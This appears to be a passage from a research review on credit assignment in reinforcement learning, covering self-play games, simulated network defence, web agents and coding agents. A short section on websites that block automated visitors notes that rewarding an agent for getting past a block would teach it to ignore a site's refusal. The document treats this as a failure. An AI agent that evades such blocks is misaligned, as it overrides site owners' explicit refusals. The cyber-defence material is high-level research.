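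*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined a separate baseline for each role with credit for each turn, based on the rewards from that turn onwards. Separate baselines mattered most in games where the roles had different returns and had only a mild effect in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Credit for each turn had mixed results. When moving first, a model trained on simplified poker scored 79.0 with it and 92.5 without it, but the model did worse without it on most other games.

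Both projects also trained models against fixed opponents. In SPIRAL, the model's win rate against one such opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model won 51% to 52% of games against its own recent versions. Neither figure settles which method taught more: a rising win rate may reflect skill or a trick that works on one opponent, and a model that learned nothing would also win half its games against itself. MARSHAL's tests on other games are more informative. The scores are for models trained on tic-tac-toe:

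| Game | Self-play, moving first / second | Fixed opponent, moving first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four, not used in training | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |

The fixed opponent produced a better tic-tac-toe player, but less of what it taught carried over to Connect Four.

### What goes wrong in security research

Published work on network security usually trains the defender, so the attacker is the opponent, but credit assignment poses the same problem for both sides. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, to security. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 mistakes and found an average of 5.8:

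| Mistake | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't show that training had settled | 42.4% | 28.8% |
| Omits training settings | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Ignores variation between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% |
| Treats a partly hidden state as fully visible | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Leaves the decision process unclear | 6.1% | 53.0% |
| Ignores changes in the environment or opponent | 34.9% | 19.7% |
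| Doesn't separate learning from built-in advantages | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Doesn't justify using reinforcement learning | 12.1% | 31.8% |
| Uses an oversimplified environment | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Models the task incorrectly | 25.8% | 9.1% |
| Assumes conditions that real use can't meet | 15.2% | 13.6% |

Two of these mistakes undermine credit assignment directly. The first is treating the defender's observation as the full state, because the next state may also depend on things the defender can't see, such as credentials the attacker has stolen. The second is treating the transition rule as fixed, because it changes when the attacker changes strategy. The second mistake most commonly took the form of ignoring changes in other actors' behaviour, for instance by assuming a fixed attacker. The review excluded research that trains several agents together, where adaptive opponents are more common,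 so its figures don't describe the whole field.

McFadden and colleagues showed the effect in MiniCAGE, a simulated network of 13 machines. One scripted attacker, B-line, heads straight for a critical server, while the other, Meander, tries to take over the whole network on the way. The best possible score is zero:

| Defender trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
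| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

A defender trained against both attackers avoided the worst results but did worse than a specialist facing the attacker it had trained against. When the attacker varied, the defender trained on both averaged −60.2 and the B-line specialist −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment doesn't show how the mixed defender would handle a new attacker, because it had trained against both of the attackers used. *Trident* (2026) tested existing defenders against a 7-billion-parameter language model that could learn as it attacked. In one simulator, this attacker eliminated more than 99% of the defenders' reward.

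### Sparse and dense rewards for network defence

Trainers often score a network defender at every step, with penalties for lost machines and for certain actions. These dense rewards are a hand-written form of targeted credit. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, compared them with simpler, sparse rewards. The researchers used MiniCAGE and Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 machines. For each setting, they trained 25 defenders and tested each over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

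The results give the average number of machines the attacker held, so lower is better. The count includes machines that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step. The usual observation and reward can omit these machines.

| Reward at each step in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if the attacker holds no machine | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| −1 if the attacker holds every machine | 10.29 | 2.77 |
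| Both of the above | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for each machine the attacker holds | 6.29 | – |
| The same, plus penalties for costly actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In MiniCAGE, defenders were trained with either adapted versions of the sparse rewards or the standard dense reward. The sparse rewards had a small advantage, but in the worst 5% of cases the attacker held 3.11 machines against defenders trained with the positive reward and 2.02 against those trained with the standard one. Defenders trained with the positive reward allowed far fewer takeovers of important machines but slightly more disruption of the critical server.

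The result doesn't support giving a single score at the end of a long task. The defender can receive the positive reward at every step, and each episode starts with an uncompromised network, so even an untrained defender receives it often. The negative reward is also sparse, but it becomes rarer as the defender improves, so the defender has less to learn from.

The order of moves also affected the results. In Yawning Titan, the attacker held fewer than one machine on average against defenders trained with the combined reward when the order was fixed, but 4.50 when it was random. The attacker's strategy never changed, so the study provides little evidence about credit assignment against an opponent that adapts.

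### Websites that block automated visitors

Ding and Wang count rate limits and bot detection among the sources of deliberate randomness on the web, but these defences can also respond to the agent. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that, for new domains, a large network now defaults to blocking any bot it identifies as an agent from pages with advertisements. A site can also detect an agent without visibly blocking it. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites one survey in which 29% of 50,000 popular sites loaded scripts that checked for signs of automated browsers, and another in which 2.9% of 10,000 sites blocked crawlers.

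Suppose a site flags a session at step 6 and blocks it at step 30 without giving a reason. If the agent would otherwise have succeeded 60% of the time, its chance of success drops from 60% to zero at step 6. A critic whose input is only ordinary pages keeps predicting 60% until the block appears, so it assigns −0.6 to step 30. With enough blocked attempts, it could learn which earlier actions tend to precede a block, but its predictions would become outdated when the site changed its rules. GRPO would penalize all the steps equally, which is right on average for the current rules but very noisy.

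Comparing successful and failed attempts has a similar weakness. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) looks for a late point where the agent was in similar states in two attempts at the same task but took different actions, and favours points with evidence of the failure nearby. This works well for a wrong click whose effect soon appears, but when an action causes a block 24 steps later, there is no such evidence near the action.

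Some blocks have nothing to do with the agent's choices. In the best run of *Avenir-Web* (2026), sites blocked 31 of 300 tasks before the agent had taken any action. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) found that some evaluations count such obstacles as the agent's failures, while others don't report them. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on live websites and built a browser system that records the type of failure, to separate failures caused by unstable websites from the model's mistakes.

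Discarding blocked attempts is reasonable when the site refuses all automated visitors. But if the agent's own behaviour caused the block, discarding the attempt removes the evidence against that behaviour. Rewarding the agent for getting past the block would be worse, because it would teach the agent to ignore a site's refusal.

### Freezing and replaying the defender

A simulator can save the defender's memory and strategy along with the state of the network. The trainer can then restore all three and run two branches that differ only in the agent's action. The defender may react differently in each branch, but it follows the same strategy in both, so the comparison is as valid as in a restored code repository. If the simulator didn't save the defender's memory, a flag the defender raised at step 6 would be missing when the trainer restored step 7.

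*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, recommends fixed opponents for early experiments because they make errors easier to find. It warns that policies trained only against fixed opponents are brittle, and calls for opponents that switch strategies, adapt and train alongside the agent.

Training against a population of saved opponents is a compromise that keeps each opponent fixed during a comparison but prevents the agent from relying on one opponent's weaknesses. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) trains the attacker and defender in turn and mixes a sample of older attacks into the defender's training so that the defender doesn't forget them.

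The mix of defenders affects the credit A and B receive. In the earlier example, if half the defenders are from before the adaptation and half from after, A succeeds 45% of the time on average and B succeeds 40%. An agent that can't tell the defenders apart would learn to prefer A, although A succeeds only 20% of the time against the newer ones.

An agent trained against a frozen defender also can't learn how its behaviour will change future defenders. To measure that effect, the trainer would have to retrain the defender against each version of the agent's policy before comparing the results. In the example, this would show that using A in 30% of attempts is better than using it in 60%.

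In real networks, an attacker may also enter months or years before acting. Hicks and colleagues point out that short simulated episodes favour short-term wins and prevent an agent from learning about effects that occur after the episode ends. Restoring a saved defender would not help if the episode ends before the attack begins.

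## Does determinism explain the progress of coding agents?

Coding agents improved earlier and faster than most other agents, and determinism offers a tempting explanation:

1. Credit assignment limits how fast an agent learns from long tasks.
2. Determinism makes credit assignment cheaper.
3. A code repository is close to deterministic.
4. Coding agents therefore had an advantage over agents in random or partly hidden environments.

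The claim about repositories is the best supported. Once trainers have pinned the packages and discarded tasks with flaky tests, most commands and test results are repeatable. The claim about the resources used to measure a step needs to be amended, because the measurement requires an environment that can be restored, and determinism only reduces the number of branches.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that developers used the step-level credit that determinism makes easier to measure. A developer who trains only on the final test result gains nothing from being able to measure every step.

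### An agent trained on final test results

Golubev and colleagues documented such a case in 2025. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model that often wrote badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 repair tasks and trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed, leaving out turns with formatting errors. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using ten attempts per task. The reward for each attempt was 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. As in GRPO, every token in an attempt had the same advantage.

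The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Stage | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After imitation | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After reinforcement learning with up to 65,000 tokens of context | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After further training with up to 131,000 tokens | 39.0% | 58.4% |

Assigning credit evenly therefore nearly doubled the success rate. The model also improved on newer tasks held out of training, from about 14.5% to 35.0% on tasks from May 2025 and to 31.7% on tasks from June.

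The last column helps explain why such a crude signal worked. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and the original model would have failed all ten attempts at 69% of the benchmark's tasks. Imitation lowered that share to 57%. By the end of training, one attempt solved almost as many tasks as ten attempts had solved after imitation, so much of the gain probably came from reliably solving tasks the model could already solve occasionally. The ten-attempt figure also kept rising, so the model learned to solve new tasks too.

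Giving every step equal credit works well for some failures. In many of the longest attempts, the agent got stuck in a loop and repeated itself until it ran out of context. Almost every step in a loop deserves blame, so telling them apart gains little. Golubev and colleagues warn against the common practice of discarding these overlong attempts, because the agent is then never penalised for looping and may do it more often.

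They still describe credit assignment as a fundamental challenge, and they expect noisy, inefficient updates when one advantage is spread over thousands of tokens. They suggest rewarding partial progress, using a critic, and generating several continuations from a shared beginning.

Their comparison with other agents shows how little a benchmark score reveals about the method of training:

| Agent | Main training method | Before | After |
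|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, 72B | Reinforcement learning | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| DeepSWE-32B | Reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 42.2% |
| SkyRL-Agent-14B | Reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Imitating a stronger model | 14.3% | 40.2% |
| Skywork-SWE-32B | Imitating a stronger model | 6.4% | 38.0% |
| SWE-Gym-32B | Imitating a stronger model | 7.0% | 20.6% |

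Imitating stronger models produced scores as high as reinforcement learning did, without assigning credit to any step. But the stronger models may have learned by reinforcement, in which case the imitating agents benefited indirectly from credit assignment, so the comparison doesn't show that credit assignment was unnecessary.

Later models started from a much higher level. The 9-billion-parameter model that Cui and colleagues used for SWE-MILE solved 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified before they trained it, well above the final score of the 72-billion-parameter model. GRPO added 4.6 points and SWE-MILE's targeted credit added 10.2. On this evidence, credit assignment did limit how much the model learned, but the improvement in starting models was larger than either gain. Spreading credit evenly across steps can also fail outright, even in a repository that a trainer can restore. In the SPROUT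 experiments, GRPO lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench by ten points. Credit assignment may matter more once a model has learned the basic skills and the remaining tasks are longer.

### Keeping the final signal clean

If coding agents made their early progress with every step in a run receiving equal credit, determinism may have helped mainly by making the final score reliable. How much that reliability matters depends on whether scoring errors accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones.

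Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 11.4% of its tasks on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, a verifier that randomly rejects 10% of correct patches would pass about 10.3% of attempts, all of them correct. A verifier that instead accepts 10% of wrong patches would pass every correct attempt plus another 8.9% of attempts, so 44% of the passing attempts would be wrong. A model trained to imitate those passing attempts would learn from many wrong patches.

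Random errors in a test suite usually reject correct patches, which does less harm than accepting wrong ones. One flaky test is enough to reject a correct patch, but a wrong patch passes by chance only if every test that should fail happens to pass. A weak agent's rare successes are therefore usually informative. Wrong patches can still pass because of gaps in the tests, but randomness doesn't cause those gaps.

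Determinism can help an agent learn even if the trainer never restores a state or compares two actions. In that case, the advantage comes from getting the same test result whenever the same code is checked, and an agent in a random environment with a reliable verifier would have part of that advantage.

### Other explanations

The most obvious alternative to determinism as an explanation is that trainers can check code automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI capability had clearly accelerated, apparently around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It describes programming and mathematics as natural targets for reinforcement learning and adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

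Essays are a better test than mathematics of whether determinism or checkable results explain the progress of coding agents. A written mathematical solution has a checkable answer and is also easy to resume from any point, so it fits both explanations. An essay in a text file is as deterministic and restorable as a source file, but no test suite can judge the quality of its argument. If determinism were enough, learning to write a better essay should be as easy as learning to fix a bug.

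Coding agents may also have progressed because language models are pretrained on a large amount of code. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and pretraining supplied them. The 72-billion-parameter model could already solve 31% of the benchmark's tasks in ten tries, and training on its own successes nearly doubled its success rate per attempt.

Trainers can also easily copy a repository and run hundreds of attempts at once. The copies must be isolated from one another, but they don't have to be deterministic. A simulated casino could be copied in the same way even though its outcomes are random, but a live shop could not, because every attempt would draw on the same stock of goods.

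Spending also helps explain the progress of coding agents. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that AI models' ability to complete long tasks was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending, which implies that part of the acceleration came from rapidly increasing a budget that started small. Software companies have good reason to spend much of that budget on code because they can use coding agents themselves and sell them to other programmers.

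These explanations predict different results if a researcher changes one thing and keeps the tasks, the model and the number of attempts the same where possible:

| Explanation | Change to make | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Precise credit from restored states | Forbid restoring a state during an attempt | Learning slows greatly |
| Clean final signal | Make commands or tests fail at random | Learning slows even with even credit |
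| Checkable outcomes | Replace the tests with a reader's opinion of the patch | Learning slows although every command stays deterministic |
| Code in pretraining | Use a newly invented programming language | Learning slows although the tests stay the same |
| Cheap copies | Allow far fewer attempts | The lead over other agents disappears |
| Commercial demand | Spend as much on another field | The other field catches up |

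Parts of this experiment have been run. Comparing replay with GRPO amounts to comparing training with and without restored states, and replay scored about five points higher. Corrupting 10% of the replayed steps removed about half of that lead, which suggests that precise credit is sensitive to noise. However, the noise affected only the branches, not the attempts the model learned from. Sakib added tool faults to the attempts themselves, but in a simulated back office rather than a repository.

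A full experiment would combine two of these changes by training agents in repositories with and without random faults, testing even and targeted credit in each. If determinism helps mainly through credit assignment, the faults should reduce targeted credit's advantage over even credit. If it helps mainly by keeping noise out of the final signal, the faults should hurt both methods about equally.

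### Learning in random environments

Determinism is not necessary for learning long tasks. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a neural network called TD-Gammon to play backgammon, where each player rolls two dice before every move. The network estimated the chance of winning from each position and learned from the changes in these estimates as it played against itself. A version trained on 1.5 million of these games lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

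In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro argued that the dice helped TD-Gammon learn. They forced the program into a wide variety of positions, including ones it would never have chosen, whereas a program that plays itself at a deterministic game may keep revisiting a small set of positions. The dice also bring a game to an end even when both players move at random, so the untrained network always received a result.

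Backgammon has other features that make randomness manageable. A player's move has a fixed result, and chance enters only with the next roll, so the program can compare the exact positions its possible moves lead to. The board is fully visible, the rules determine the winner without error, and a computer can play millions of games.

A recent example with far longer attempts is Craftax, a dungeon game that generates a new world for each attempt. An attempt can last 100,000 steps. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that earned 71% of the maximum return. The agent was a network of only 14 million parameters, trained from scratch with PPO over 20 billion steps.

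The game rewards each of 67 achievements the first time the player unlocks it, so the agent didn't have to learn from a single score at the end. Early achievements also make later ones possible. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 attempts of up to 10,000 steps each. It placed a stone in about 1% of attempts and entered the dungeon in 0.4%, but 53 of the achievements appeared to be out of reach without learning. The agent learned first from the easy rewards, and the skills it gained helped it reach others.

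The Craftax agent also trained on far more steps, 20 billion in total. Li and colleagues trained their coding agents on 24,000 attempts of at most 50 steps, or 1.2 million steps at most, not counting branches. The Craftax agent took more than 16,000 times as many. If each step in a repository took one second, 20 billion steps would take over 600 years of sandbox time. A fast simulator lets a trainer average out luck with more attempts, but a coding agent's attempts are too slow for that. Removing luck therefore matters more when training a large language model than when training a small network on a game.

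### What makes a task learnable

How soon a good action makes a visible difference may be a better predictor than determinism. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues developed this idea in two 2023 papers, one on deterministic environments and one on random ones. They found that in deterministic games, standard algorithms usually succeeded when the action that looked best if followed by random play was also the best if followed by expert play.

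*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends this to environments with chance events. Its algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, estimates the value of each action from the results, improves those estimates with a few rounds of looking ahead, and then chooses the best action. The difficulty of a task is its effective horizon,

H = min over k of [ k + log_A(1/Δₖ²) ]

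where A is the number of possible actions and k is any number of rounds after which the highest estimate always belongs to an optimal action. At k = 1, the algorithm uses the estimates for random play as they are. Δₖ is the smallest gap between the estimate for a best action and that for a worse one. Apart from other factors, such as the length of the task, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to A^H.

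The web form with ten yes-or-no fields that accepts only one combination is completely deterministic. A user who answers the remaining fields at random has a 1 in 512 chance of completing the form after a correct first answer and no chance after a wrong one, so at k = 1 the gap is 1/512 and the sum in the brackets is 1 + log₂(512²) = 19. Each further round of looking ahead doubles the gap, which lowers the sum by 1. At k = 10 the gap is 1, so H = 10 and A^H = 1,024, which is the number of possible combinations.

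Now consider another task with two possible actions, in which only the first choice matters and the right one raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%. Looking further ahead wouldn't widen the gap, so k = 1 is best and H is about 3.6. If outages then ruin 30% of attempts at random, the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28 and H rises to about 4.7:

| Task | Best k | Smallest gap at that k | H | A^H |
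|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early choice matters visibly | 1 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| Same task with outages | 1 | 0.28 | 4.7 | 25.5 |
| Deterministic form | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,024 |

Outages double the last figure, but the figure for the form is still about 40 times higher. Randomness makes learning harder, but much less than a reward that depends on getting everything right does.

Across a range of random environments, SQIRL's performance correlated strongly with that of PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm. In some of the harder grid mazes, including ones where the agent has to find a key before it can open a door, none of the algorithms succeeded within 5 million steps.

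A language model starts reinforcement learning with a pretrained policy rather than a random one, so the gaps that matter are those under that initial policy. Random typing would almost never repair a repository, so the effective horizon would be impractically long. A model pretrained on a lot of code already succeeds often enough for a good edit to stand out. Pretraining therefore helps explain the progress of coding agents, because it shortens the effective horizon before reinforcement learning begins.

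Skills learned on code may also carry over to random environments. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four general-purpose coding agents into a randomly generated world. The agents defeated the game's final boss in a little over 27 hours, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. They coped with chance by debugging their programs and trying again, which was possible because death in the game isn't final. Their success doesn't show that they learned to handle chance in a random environment.

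### The record in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

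Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks consist of reading and writing text, so random events in the environment can't explain the weaker results. The lack of automatic scoring is a more likely cause, although the tasks may also be harder in other ways.

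METR's earlier work came closer to comparing environments. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including irreversible mistakes, effects that may have causes other than the agent's actions, and success that is hard to measure. These three roughly correspond to missing saved states, luck and the lack of a verifier. Messiness hindered AI models more than people, but METR found similar rates of improvement on messier and tidier tasks. This is some evidence against the theory that models improve mainly in tidy environments. However, the ratings combine many properties, and all the tasks were tidy enough for a benchmark.

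Data from inside OpenAI don't follow the expected order either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If determinism alone explained success, the agents would do better on serving code, which a programmer can rerun many times, than on training runs, which can suffer random hardware faults and are expensive to repeat. The comparison is weak evidence, because noticing a fault may be easier than writing fast, correct software. Serving code is also not fully deterministic, since its speed varies with the load on the machines.

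The same agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. New models, better tools and more experienced users could all have contributed, and nobody held the environment fixed while changing the rest.

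Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. Both sets of horizons concern work on computers, much of it code. If he is right, even coding agents' progress looks quite different depending on how clearly a task defines success, and a benchmark of repeatable, checkable tasks will overstate the part of the progress that depends on those properties.

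The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this bias. It gives agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, product design and animation, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Agents have therefore also progressed rapidly on tasks that a test suite can't check.

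That result weakens the idea that agents improve only where their work is graded automatically, but it provides little evidence about determinism, because most of these projects also consist of files that an agent can save, reopen and revise. A more informative comparison would pair projects of similar difficulty, one using only local files and the other depending on live services or other people's replies, and train the same model on each.
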